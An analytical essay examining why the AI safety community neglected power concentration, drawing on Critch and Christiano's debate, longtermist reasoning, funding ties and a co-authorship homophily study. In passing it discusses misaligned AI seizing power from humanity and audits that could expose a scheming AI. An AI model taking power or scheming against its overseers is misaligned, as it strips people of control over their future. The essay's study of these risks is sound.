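Critch attributes only part of the aversion to those student conversations. For a time, he writes, influential people in the rationality community deliberately avoided discussing multi/multi problems, and he sometimes did the same. They feared that businesses and governments would go to war over whose values AI would serve, "ideologically or physically", if they started worrying about it. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, accounted for a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI, so it had some reason to be careful.

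Critch quotes, with permission, a message in which Yudkowsky looks back on that period. Yudkowsky recalls having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly AI" was his early name for safe and benevolent AI.) He holds Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, at least a little responsible for destroying that sense of common purpose.

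In Critch's account, people thought the fight over who would control AI was important but kept quiet for fear of starting it. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, they were a relay station that received the signal and chose not to pass it on. The damage would have come later, as newcomers read the forums, found little about who would control AI, and could not know that the silence was deliberate. Critch allows that the silence may once have been right, but he thought it was pointless by 2021, because companies and states were already competing and tact on a web forum would not get OpenAI and DeepMind to merge. One commenter was less forgiving and wrote that the importance of competition had been "blindingly obvious in 1995".

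Critch also blames the community's attitude to politics. *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, is among the most quoted posts on LessWrong. By Critch's count, 32 posts that cite it have a score of at least 32 from readers' votes. Yudkowsky opens the essay by warning that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics, though he doesn't tell them to be apolitical. Critch guesses that readers who distrusted themselves avoided the subject and so never got practice at it, and that the community then attracted more people who already disliked politics. At least five people he respects had told him they find it difficult to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagree with them.

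The citation count is evidence that the essay is famous, but not that it changed what anyone worked on. A comment under the 2020 post is a small example of the norm in action. Critch had written warmly about holding technology companies accountable, and Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust, as when established firms capture their regulator and use it to keep competitors out. Filan then apologised for "the political nature" of his comment and said he didn't know how to make it less political without missing the point. The norm led him to apologise but didn't stop him from making the argument, and any comments that other people decided not to write left no record.

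Another of Critch's explanations starts with MIRI's 2015 research agenda, which was about aligning a single AI with a single person or group. This was a sensible place to begin, since mathematicians usually start with the simplest nontrivial case. But Critch speculates that MIRI's friends went on to defend this framing too hard because prominent outsiders denied that there was any problem at all. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, was comparing worries about human-level AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. (Critch writes in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that a talk by Ng at Berkeley in 2010 had convinced him such AI would arrive in his lifetime.) In an argument with Ng, it was more urgent to establish that a powerful system might not do what people want than to discuss the fact that people want different things.

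This account plausibly describes a quarrel narrowing a field's agenda, as the hypothesis requires. But the opponents were sceptics in mainstream machine learning, who weren't asking anyone to think about justice.

Lastly, Critch thinks people tend to treat a problem as unreal until they can imagine a solution. MIRI had suffered from this for years. People would ask what a solution to alignment would look like, and when nobody could tell them, they concluded there was no problem. He thought people were now treating cooperation among many AI systems and their owners the same way. If so, research would help more than persuasion, and he had hopes for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe and colleagues, which had begun to break the subject into well-defined questions. Critch had similarly argued that governments find it easier to demand something of companies by law once researchers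 have shown that it can be done.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and was one of the field's most respected researchers, replied in the comments that Critch was lumping together two different activities. One is studying how conflict and bargaining might prevent everyone from getting things that everyone wants. The other is working out how to shift the balance of power and choosing what to do on that basis. Christiano thought the alignment community did a lot of the first and traditionally avoided the second.

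Critch roughly estimated that less than 2% of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, involved several AI systems, compared with something like 10 to 20% of the work in the effective altruist and rationalist community. These are one person's impressions, and the lower share at NeurIPS is unsurprising, since most machine learning papers have nothing to do with the future of society. The topics he counted matter more than the percentages, because someone could work on all of them for years without asking who will own the AI. They include game theory among AIs, alignment schemes that serve several people, bargaining solutions, and AI designs that can give assurances to other organisations.

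Christiano said that his own avoidance of power struggles was "an explicit decision to prioritize win-wins", especially reducing the chance of outcomes that nobody wants. His earlier comments in the discussion of the 2020 post support this. He called improving institutions in anticipation of AI one of the most important things anyone could do to make the world better, though he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He may have been wrong about that, but he seems to have considered the question rather than overlooked it.

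Christiano also argued that most of Critch's causes would discourage only the pursuit of power. *Politics is the Mind-Killer* mainly warns against doing politics, and doesn't stop anyone from analysing how other people's politics might destroy the world. Friends fall out over who should be in charge, but rarely over bargaining theory. Christiano thought that even Yudkowsky was complaining about what Musk did and didn't object to people analysing conflict.

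Critch is mostly right about the essay and about half right about Yudkowsky. Musk had funded a rival project, but the wise fools had only asked, "Friendly to who?" That question is about who will benefit from AI and who will control it, and Yudkowsky remembers having to fight to preserve the common purpose each time it came up.

### Critch's answer

Critch agreed that his community thought about these problems more than the average machine learning researcher did, but said this was irrelevant because he was comparing his community with the people who will shape the future, "the most skilled people who are going around shifting the balance of power". He exempted Christiano and encouraged readers to work for him. He was concerned about the average LessWrong reader and the average researcher interested in alignment.

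Critch divided the subject of power into three activities: understanding how power works, working out what to do about it, and doing it. He suggested that many people are afraid of being manipulated, and feel manipulated when they see someone acting to gain or shift power. Their fear, anger or disgust then spreads to the first two activities, so they avoid even thinking about power.

He then set this out as a causal model:

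- Fear of manipulation strengthens people's commitment to clear thinking, which he considers healthy.
- Commitment to clear thinking makes people better at reasoning about power, which is probably why the community does better than mainstream machine learning.
- In some people, fear of manipulation turns into avoidance of the topic, and this makes them worse at reasoning about power.
- Together with early habits of talking about one AI and one user, these effects make it easy for a bubble to form in which people ignore power and count on single-user alignment to save the world.

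His remedy is to calm the fear while keeping the commitment to clear thinking.

The problem with the model is that fear makes people both better and worse at thinking about power, so almost any level of skill in the community would be consistent with it. Testing it would require comparing individuals, to see whether those who most fear manipulation also know least about power. Critch doesn't claim much for the model, and says he is more confident that the community is weak at thinking about power than in any particular explanation of why. He also lists disdain for people who are good at thinking about power as a variable, but gives it no part in the four effects. A fuller version might have included it, since contempt for a group is an obvious reason to ignore its subject. Even then, the people he describes as skilled at shifting the balance of power sound more like politicians and executives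 than AI ethics researchers.

The last item in the list is a reason why ignoring power might be dangerous as well as careless. Critch had pointed out that a popular idea for using aligned AI, which is to build powerful systems specifically to make the world safer, amounts to "aiming to take over the world in the name of making it safer". Christiano also opposed such plans, and replied that aligned AI could instead help people negotiate and draft agreements.

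Christiano's argument about bargaining among AI systems is stronger than Critch's. Critch gave no figures to counter Christiano's, and the standard Critch proposed is too demanding to single out AI safety, because almost any group of researchers would look naive next to a successful politician.

Christiano conceded that the community spent less time on arguments about shifting the balance of power and traditionally avoided the activity. This concession matters more to the hypothesis about AI safety than his defence of the community's record on game theory, because the hypothesis is mainly about power concentration.

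Power concentration also fits badly into Christiano's division. The insurance company that automates its work and ends up with ministers who do what it asks is an example. A researcher who studied it would have to ask who gains power and how to stop them, which sounds like politics. But almost everyone outside the company would benefit from the answer, which makes it close to the win-wins that Christiano wanted to prioritise. Someone wary of political arguments could easily treat the topic as politics and avoid it, without ever deciding that it was unimportant.

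Whether this amounts to neglect depends on how large people think the risk is. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15 to 25%, and the chance of extinction from the interactions of many individually obedient systems at about 50%. By those estimates, 10 to 20% of the community's effort is far too little to spend on problems with several AIs. Most of his colleagues had different estimates. Christiano had already suggested, in the 2020 discussion, that Critch's unusual priorities came mostly from unusual estimates of the risks. If so, the colleagues who brushed him off may have been giving these risks the attention that their own evidence warranted. Their estimates may also have been low because they disliked the subject, and neither man's argument can rule that out.

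They had heard of the danger. In the same discussion Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described a future in which AI systems obey a small minority, who gain absolute power and abuse it. She compared this with the standard story of AI that obeys nobody, listed what would make one or the other more urgent, and said she was less convinced than Critch that the social problem should come first. Critch's title uses both "blind spot" and "blurry spot", and the second phrase fits this exchange better.

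### Before there was a rival

The causes Critch gives include fellow students, a fear of arms races, an essay about politics, a mathematician's habit and Andrew Ng. He doesn't list AI ethics, and the dates make it an unlikely cause. He places his resistance between about 2010 and 2013, while the two main AI ethics conferences began in 2018. In the 2020 post, Critch scored how neglected research areas had been. He gave fairness in machine learning 7 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 out of 10 for 2020, and every fairness paper he recommended came from 2017 to 2019. The scores are his own judgement, but they suggest he saw the field as small when his resistance was forming.

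Critch wrote about those student years roughly a decade later and may misremember them. But his memory would have to be wrong by several years to change the conclusion, and older documents also support it. *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is from 2007. A commenter on the 2021 post brought up a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky on "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. One of the paper's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI was first set up. Yudkowsky had therefore thought about "whose values?" well before Critch's fellow students asked it.

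Rivalry with the field of AI ethics therefore can't have started the aversion that Critch describes. Critch doesn't mention what the students were studying, so they may have picked up their questions from the social study of technology, one of the traditions from which AI ethics later grew. If they did, safety researchers were resisting questions from that tradition before AI ethics had a name.

An old aversion can also get worse, and the best evidence of this comes from Christiano. He wrote in 2021 that outside his community, there was heavy social pressure to turn discussions of alignment into discussions about the balance of power, and that in universities and industry this pressure was "becoming harder to resist". In his experience, arguments over power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as the study of conflict did. He didn't mind many people working on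 power, but he wanted to defend alignment as a separate project. This resembles the boundary-work that the scientists Gieryn studied used to protect their autonomy. Christiano doesn't say who was applying the pressure, although AI ethics was growing quickly in both universities and industry at the time.

Another commenter came closer to saying what the sorting hypothesis predicts. He wrote that he knew power dynamics were important but had chosen to specialise in aligning AI with a single entity and leave the rest to others, naming the governance researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He was leaving questions of power to specialists within AI safety, and he did not mention AI ethics.

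Critch spent these years trying to bring the two fields' topics together. In a 2020 post, he rated how much research in different areas would help prevent existential catastrophe. Fairness got 6 out of 10 and accountability 8, while preference learning, a staple of alignment research, got 1. He valued fairness partly because debates about it often spread resources more evenly, which works against one group gaining too much power. The Alignment Forum's moderators featured the post. Filan questioned the enthusiasm for accountability, but most of the critics defended alignment against its low scores and said little against fairness. If hostility to AI ethics had been what kept safety researchers away from questions of power, the rankings should have had a worse reception.

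Critch did not connect the problem with the quarrel between the camps until May 2023, two months after the pause letter. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he wrote that fairness, protection from bias, and employment should be unified with existential safety "rather than treated as distractions", and that people who worried about extinction were often making matters worse by dismissively calling other concerns "near termist". He was accusing his own side of treating AI ethics as a distraction, as he had treated the question "whose values?" when he was a student. He made the accusation at the height of the public fight, at least ten years after he had first felt the aversion himself.

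## Other explanations for the neglect of power

A safety researcher with no aversion to politics and no knowledge of AI ethics could still neglect power for other reasons. She might think extinction is so much worse than other outcomes that nothing else deserves her time. She might think a world with one AI developer would be safer than a world with fifty, or that nobody can do much about power. Or she might never have considered it, because her mentors worked on something else and her grant funded the same work.

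### Extinction first

Longtermists care about the very distant future, and almost nothing that people do now has predictable effects that far ahead. Most effects wash out within centuries, if not years. Extinction is the obvious exception, because nobody can undo it. This is a clear reason for longtermists to concentrate on extinction, as they very often did a decade ago, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*

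To see why permanence matters so much here, suppose a dictatorship has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of collapsing in any given century. It then has about an 11% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a one in 5 billion chance of lasting 10,000 years. Someone who thinks in millions of years can regard even a terrible regime of this kind as a brief episode, and would give up a great deal to make extinction slightly less likely.

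The same reasoning favours work on misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) over work on people who misuse AI. Hutchinson points out that humans tend to have goals for which other humans are useful, so even a tyrant usually has reasons to keep his subjects alive, while a misaligned AI might have none.

Many safety researchers did rank the dangers this way. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, when the public quarrel was most intense. Many of them thought a takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat, though the interviewer found more dissent than expected. The interviewer also asked which research or other activity would do most to reduce existential risk. An answer could address power, since a permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, but the question excluded temporary harms.

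The argument's weak point is its assumption that tyranny is temporary. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, gives several reasons why AI could make a regime last. A government run by AI could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. Strikes and uprisings become less effective when machines do the work and the fighting. If one regime rules the whole world, no foreign enemy can bring it down. In the example above, these changes would push the 20% chance of collapse towards zero, and if it reached zero, the dictatorship would be as permanent as extinction.

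William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, went further in a reply to Hutchinson. He thinks that if AI systems took power from humanity, the human species would probably survive and the AI would almost certainly go on to settle other star systems, so AI safety is almost entirely about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. Another commenter thought extinction was the most likely outcome if AI took over. But if MacAskill is right, misaligned AI and human dictators pose the same kind of problem, and longtermists had no good reason to take only misaligned AI seriously.

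Hutchinson wrote because she sensed that longtermists' priorities had changed, and that they now often focus on dangers they don't expect to kill everyone, such as extreme power concentration. Some developments could justify this change. Alignment looks more promising than it did, because current models understand human goals reasonably well and more people are working on the problem. The American government seems unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. AI is also advancing at a medium-fast pace, so ambitious people can see what is coming and make plans before institutions catch up. If a machine went from useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to take control of it, and if progress were very slow, governments could adapt.

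Hutchinson also worries that part of the shift has sociological causes, which would explain it without justifying it. The turnover on OpenAI's board showed vividly how much some key players want power. American politics became more tribal, and defending democracy began to feel urgent. AI safety also gained allies who don't share longtermists' interest in the far future. Since many people find power concentration more plausible than extinction, longtermists have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise it. She is nervous that she herself is partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

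Hutchinson does not list better relations with AI ethics. The closest item is the search for allies, which suggests that contact with outsiders draws safety people towards the subject of power. Under the rivalry hypothesis, however, contact with one group of outsiders drives them away from it. The timing doesn't settle much, because the public quarrel had also faded by 2026, and better relations could have helped without Hutchinson noticing. She is also reporting an impression and gives no counts.

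### One developer might be safer

80,000 Hours considers power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, and it lists and answers the main objections to working on it. Because the list comes from people who reject most of these objections, it is better evidence of which arguments were circulating than of how many researchers believed them.

The objection most likely to appeal to a safety researcher is that concentrated power could protect people. A sole developer would have less pressure to skimp on safety because it would have no competitors. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war. If only one organisation had the most dangerous systems, terrorists could not use them to make a bioweapon. On this view, working to spread power more evenly may make a catastrophe more likely.

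80,000 Hours replies that there are other ways to manage those risks, such as regulation, international agreements and technical work on alignment. Competing for a monopoly might also be more dangerous than the monopoly itself, because rivals who expect to lose everything will take bigger risks. Some precautions also work against both dangers. For example, an audit that checks whether anyone has tampered with a system's goals could expose a scheming executive or a scheming AI. Still, 80,000 Hours thinks it's unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks overall. The objection still holds for anyone who believes that racing is the main danger.

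There is some evidence that the objection matched a common instinct. In a talk to effective altruists, published in 2025, Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, described two ways of fearing AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which AI gives a small band of terrorists the abilities of the world's best biologists, and they want central control. Others fear concentrated power, in which a few officials or companies control AI and, through it, what everyone else sees and does, and they want decentralisation. Ngo said that AI governance researchers tended to fear anarchy, and guessed that most of his listeners did too. He thought this might explain why they paid so much attention to bioweapons.

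If he was right, many safety researchers favoured a remedy that would concentrate power further. That would have given them a reason, unrelated to AI ethics, to overlook the problem. Ngo warned that AI safety might do harm by centralising power over AI and so creating the conditions for a takeover. He compared this with environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which he blames for climate change.

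Ngo himself leans towards the fear of concentrated power, and at the time of the talk he was publicly arguing that a Republican victory in the American election would probably be better. He linked the fear of concentrated power to Elon Musk and the Republicans, and the fear of anarchy to Democrats. A reader objected that left-leaning critics of technology companies had complained about concentrated corporate power for years, and that antitrust law exists to break it up. Ngo conceded the point about corporate power. The reader also noted that almost none of these critics belonged to AI safety and that most were hostile to it.

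That exchange offers the rivalry hypothesis a little support. The critics overlap with AI ethics, and a safety researcher who cared a lot about concentrated power had left them out of his account of the debate. But their interest in the subject hadn't kept him away from it. He approached it from the opposite side of American politics and worried mainly about government officials.

### Hard to solve and easy to make worse

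A researcher might also think that extreme concentration of power will be avoided without dedicated work on the problem. AI may turn out less transformative than people expect, or voters, journalists and established institutions may successfully defend their influence. Would-be tyrants may hesitate to rely on AI systems that could act against them. 80,000 Hours accepts these possibilities but thinks the probability of extreme concentration is still high enough to be very concerning.

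Some people suggest that life under concentrated power might be tolerable, because ordinary people could be far richer than today's billionaires and a ruler who cannot lose power has less reason to torture dissidents. 80,000 Hours does not find this very convincing, because a completely secure ruler also has no incentive to keep serving anyone else's interests, and the sort of person who seizes power probably has other bad traits.

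The opposite worry is that nobody can stop power from concentrating. If one developer gets a huge lead, that developer may decide what happens next, and most of the people who would benefit from concentration are already powerful enough to block reforms. But 80,000 Hours replies that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a small group took over, so a very broad coalition might form against it.

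Fear of doing harm is probably the best reason for a careful person to avoid the subject of power. A detailed account of how a few people could use AI to take over a country also serves as instructions for doing it. People who come to believe that everyone else is trying to seize power may try to seize it first. Critch remembered a similar fear of provoking a race in the early days of the field. A law that puts AI companies under close government supervision also makes it harder for an executive to take over but easier for an official.

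In 2025, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people into AI safety careers, called power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems. It also recommended milder language, since "power grabs" sounds "spicier" than "power concentration". Yet it advised most people to bear the problem in mind for now rather than work on it directly, and the reasons it gave had nothing to do with AI ethics.

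### Recruits, money and employers

Most people don't choose a research topic by weighing up the dangers, though all these explanations assume that researchers do. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. The student notices only later how much influence one community has gained over the way companies, journalists and governments think about AI. The student follows this path because the AI safety reading came first, not because anyone warned them off AI ethics.

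*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography, meaning they observed the community at work. This method suits their question of how the community sustains itself, and *Epistemic Norms* credits them with identifying close-knit networks and shared jargon as sources of the community's influence. The method can't show what share of members avoid the subject of power or, without a comparable study of AI ethics, whether AI safety is unusually closed.

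Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she began her project in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to give a small, tight-knit community much more reach. Some computer science professors took grants from his fund to get a semester off teaching, and saw them as no different from other grants. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they really liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. These are anecdotes from a critic of the movement, but they describe an ordinary way for an agenda to spread. A professor can spend a year on a funder's favourite problem without believing that it matters more than corporate power, or even having an opinion about corporate power.

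The amount of money at stake is harder to determine. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the view that AI surpassing humans is the key to solving social problems attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. That comparison is too broad to show how safety funders treat research on power. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which her study appeared, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. But these fellowships are a way of gaining political influence, so a dislike of power is unlikely to explain them.

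Ties to AI companies could discourage research on how those companies might gain power. Émile Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of the same movement that produced AI safety. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies. A safety researcher at one of these firms can expect her employer to welcome work on deception in its models. If she studies how the firm might come to dominate the economy, however, she is examining its business plan. Friends who work elsewhere but hope to join her may avoid the subject for the same reason. Torres is a fierce opponent of the movement, but the conflict of interest doesn't depend on Torres's views about its ideology.

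People also tend to work on what they are good at. In his talk, Ngo said that the early AI safety community needed people who would question assumptions others took for granted and think abstractly about how to have the biggest impact. As AI safety began to influence governments, it needed people who understood history and politics, and he thought it had been bad at that kind of thinking. Its members considered the long-term future of AI, but "the next 20 years of politics" felt less relevant to them. This lack of skill would persist even if the rivalry with AI ethics ended.

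The published papers are consistent with skills and methods mattering a lot. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. The three technical subfields that account for 72% of them are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; red-teaming, attacking a model to find its weaknesses; and alignment training. Only about 1% of the papers study people. Almost 94% rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers, and no benchmark measures a company's access to government ministers.

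Catastrophic risks, which AI safety researchers cite in public to justify their field, are almost absent from these papers too. The rivalry can't explain that gap, because no one thinks extinction belongs to AI ethics. A paper on interpretability may still be meant to prevent a catastrophe it never mentions, so the topic's absence is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. It is harder to say the same about power, because few of the techniques in these papers would help against a company that uses obedient software to get its way.

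Some of the reluctance may come from computer science in general. Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that they put together their journal issue partly because papers that named power had trouble finding a publisher. Earlier reviewers, even at interdisciplinary computing venues, had written comments along the lines of "don't name power". Burrell and Metcalf had looked for papers with this problem, so they can't say how common it is. But Burrell places herself roughly within AI ethics, and if her colleagues also struggle to publish on power, safety researchers could have picked up the same reluctance from computing venues. *Whose Safety?* reports that 97% of safety researchers' peer-reviewed papers appear in those venues.

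### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about which topics researchers neglect, which researchers neglect them most, and what would change their minds.

| Explanation | Topics that should suffer most | People who should neglect them most | What should reduce the neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with AI ethics | Inequality, corporate power, labour | Those who define themselves against AI ethics | Better relations, or different vocabulary |
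| Extinction comes first | Anything unlikely to kill everyone | Committed longtermists | Reasons to expect permanent tyranny |
| Concentration is protective | Monopoly and central control | Those who most fear racing or bioweapons | Evidence that centralising AI is itself dangerous |
| Power is too hard or risky to work on | Any topic without a safe, well-defined project | Cautious people, whatever they think of ethics | Projects that are hard to misuse |
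| Skills and methods | All structural topics, including war | Researchers trained only in machine learning | Hiring historians and social scientists |
| Funders and employers | The power of AI companies | Staff, grantees and hopeful applicants | Independent money |

For this purpose, the norm against politics that Critch described belongs with the explanations based on skills and methods, because it too should affect every structural topic that divides people.

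Hutchinson's account fits the extinction row well. The developments she describes, such as better alignment and worse government, should change the views of someone who had been comparing risks all along. Ngo's audience fits the third row. The rivalry row has less evidence so far, though Critch's accusation that his own side treated fairness and employment as distractions belongs there.

### Arms races and inequality

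The best test is to compare structural topics that people strongly associate with AI ethics, such as inequality and corporate power, with ones they don't, such as arms races and great-power war. All four are political, and studying them requires history or economics more than benchmarks. If safety researchers lacked the skills for such work or disliked politics, we would expect them to neglect all four. If the rivalry was the main cause, we would expect them to neglect inequality and corporate power but be willing to study arms races and war.

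At first glance, the rivalry explains the neglect of power well. Fear of an AI race is widespread in AI safety, and 80,000 Hours calls competitive pressure a major reason to worry that companies will take too few precautions. Inequality gets far less attention.

The topics also differ in how directly they could lead to extinction. A war between great powers could kill billions of people. An AI race could push a company into releasing a system that nobody can control. The route from inequality to extinction has more steps, and most of them are speculative. A researcher who cared only about extinction and didn't know Timnit Gebru's work would therefore pick much the same topics as one who avoided everything she works on.

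Separating the two explanations requires topics that break this pattern, such as a coup by a head of state whose military AI is loyal to him personally. Such a coup probably wouldn't kill everyone, and nobody thinks of it as an ethics topic. Someone who puts extinction first would therefore be expected to neglect it, while the rivalry gives no reason to. The comparison with corporate power is imperfect, however, because funders and employers in the AI industry have much less to lose from research on presidents and generals.

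The predictions are reversed for accountability. The rivalry predicts that safety researchers will neglect it, because the word is part of the FAccT conference's name. The extinction-first argument predicts that they will take an interest, because a company that answers to nobody can cut corners on a dangerous system. The evidence is mixed. Hutchinson thinks good whistleblower provisions at AI companies would help to reveal many of the largest risks, and 80,000 Hours recommends them along with audits and transparency rules, so safety advocates do support accountability as policy. But in the peer-reviewed literature, *Whose Safety?* found that only 0.4% of safety papers audit a system. Rivalry could explain the low figure, but so could a preference for experiments that researchers can run on their own computers.

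A deeper problem with sorting topics by their relevance to extinction is that the rivalry could have influenced judgments of relevance. Suppose it put safety researchers off reading about corporate power. They would then never learn how a dominant company might weaken the regulators who could have stopped a reckless launch, and they would sincerely rate corporate power as irrelevant to extinction. An analyst who adjusted for those ratings would conclude that researchers had chosen topics according to risk and that the rivalry had no effect, even though the rivalry had produced the ratings.

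It would help to have outsiders rate how each topic bears on extinction. Economists or historians of war could do this without caring what Gebru or Yudkowsky thinks of them. But they would have to take extinction from AI seriously enough to rate it sensibly, and many people who do have already sided with AI safety or AI ethics.

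## What co-authorship and the texts of papers show

Two teams have used published papers to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in each field treat the other. Both teams would like the fields to cooperate, and neither set out to study power, but their results help show whether safety researchers attacked AI ethics, ignored it or borrowed from it.

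### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and the other three are AIES, FAccT and a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They excluded preprints because they have not been peer reviewed and many later appear as conference papers. This choice suits AI ethics better than AI safety, whose researchers publish much of their work on laboratories' websites and forums.

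To find relevant papers, they first kept any that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, which they drew from surveys of each field. On a test set of 225 hand-labelled papers, the terms caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the titles and abstracts of the remaining 11,831 papers and reject any whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

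Keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper with only safety terms is "pure safety", one with only ethics terms is "pure ethics", and one with both is "mixed". Of the papers, 44.6% are pure safety, 45.9% are pure ethics and 9.5% are mixed. An author's label is based on the pooled scores of all her papers, so a single mixed paper is enough to make her mixed.

Most of the terms about power are on the ethics list, including "power dynamics", "power asymmetry", "distributive justice", "economic displacement" and "AI governance". The safety list has "power-seeking", which usually refers to machines, along with "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom". A safety researcher who wrote about power asymmetries would therefore no longer count as a pure safety researcher. The data can't be used to find out whether safety researchers neglect power, because the labels depend partly on whether a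 researcher writes about power.

The lists themselves are modest evidence of sorting, though. Roytburg and Miller took the terms from surveys that each field uses, and two graduate researchers, one with expertise in safety and one in ethics, reviewed them. By 2025, people who knew both fields well thought it natural to file power asymmetry under ethics and arms races under safety. The rivalry hypothesis predicts that division, but so does the theory that safety researchers sort topics by how directly they could lead to extinction.

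*Whose Safety?* has a similar problem. Harms with a direct effect on society come up in 78% of its ethics papers and only 11% of its safety papers. But the study assigns each paper to one field, and its definition of ethics includes "the unjust distribution of burdens". So a safety researcher's paper on who loses from automation would probably count as an ethics paper and raise the ethics figure.

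### A toy network

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same group. Homophily is easy to misread because the share expected by chance depends on the sizes of the groups.

In a hypothetical network of six researchers, Ana, Ben and Cho have all written papers with one another, and so have Dev, Eli and Fay. Cho and Dev have also written a paper together, which makes seven ties. If the first trio works on safety and the second on ethics, only the tie between Cho and Dev connects the two fields, so homophily (the share of ties within a field) is 6/7, or 86%.

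To see what chance would produce, keep the ties and deal out the three safety labels and three ethics labels at random. There are 20 ways to do this:

- In 2 of them, each trio gets three matching labels, and homophily is 86%.
- In the other 18, each trio has two people from one field and one from the other, so only one of its three ties joins people with the same label. Cho and Dev match in 8 of these deals, which gives 3/7, or 43%.
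- In the remaining 10 deals Cho and Dev don't match, which gives 2/7, or 29%.

The average over all 20 deals is 40%, so 86% is more than double what chance would give. But 2 of the 20 deals reach 86%, so in a network this small the result could still be luck.

Now suppose that everyone except Ana works on safety. Her two ties cross the divide and the other five don't, so homophily is 5/7, or 71%. It would be about as high if the one ethics label were given to a random person, at 71% in four cases out of six and 57% in the other two, for an average of 67%. Homophily is high only because almost everyone works on safety, and Ana's colleagues have shown no preference for working with each other.

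Roytburg and Miller did the same thing by computer, dealing out the labels at random 1,000 times. This comparison (a "label-shuffle null") tests whether the labels matter on this particular network. They also ran a second comparison (a "degree-preserving rewire null"), in which the computer redraws who is tied to whom but everyone keeps the same number of collaborators. It tests whether the result could come merely from some people having many more co-authors than others.

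### What the 83.1% measures

Homophily among authors was 83.1%, and fewer than 1% of the random networks of either kind matched it. In a second network, which links papers that share an author, homophily was 71.2%.

Homophily was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, both lower than the overall 83.1%, because a tie between the fields counts against each of them but only once in the total. For every 100 ties between the fields, the percentages imply about 277 between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors, so about 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, are within a field.

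If researchers chose co-authors at random, roughly 49% of ties would cross between the two fields. This estimate uses a rule of thumb. The University at Albany's *A Simple Model for Measuring Homophily* (2015) derives it for boys and girls in a friendship network. If one group has a share *p* of the ends of all ties and the other has a share *q*, random mixing produces a fraction 2*pq* of ties between groups. Here the shares are about 55% and 45%. Only 17% of ties actually cross between the fields, about a third of the share expected by chance.

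That comparison probably exaggerates the divide, because authors get their labels from the same papers that create their ties. Suppose two people have written three papers each, one of them together, and a coin toss decided the field of every paper. If each author's label follows the majority of their papers, the two labels will match 62.5% of the time, even though nobody chose a co-author by field. If two of the three papers are joint, the labels will match 75% of the time. Shuffling authors' labels removes this similarity, so a real network will look divided compared with a shuffled one even where no divide exists. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. The 83.1% might well still be higher than the shuffled result, but by a smaller margin.

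Errors in the labels add more uncertainty. *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions*, by Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, shows that guessing each person's category and then counting ties doesn't generally give an unbiased estimate of homophily, even when the guesses are reasonable. The paper's examples are ethnicity and gender guessed from names, and it is harder to guess from keywords whether someone is a safety researcher.

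### Half the regular authors are mixed

Roytburg and Miller dropped the 78% of authors with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 who remained, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed.

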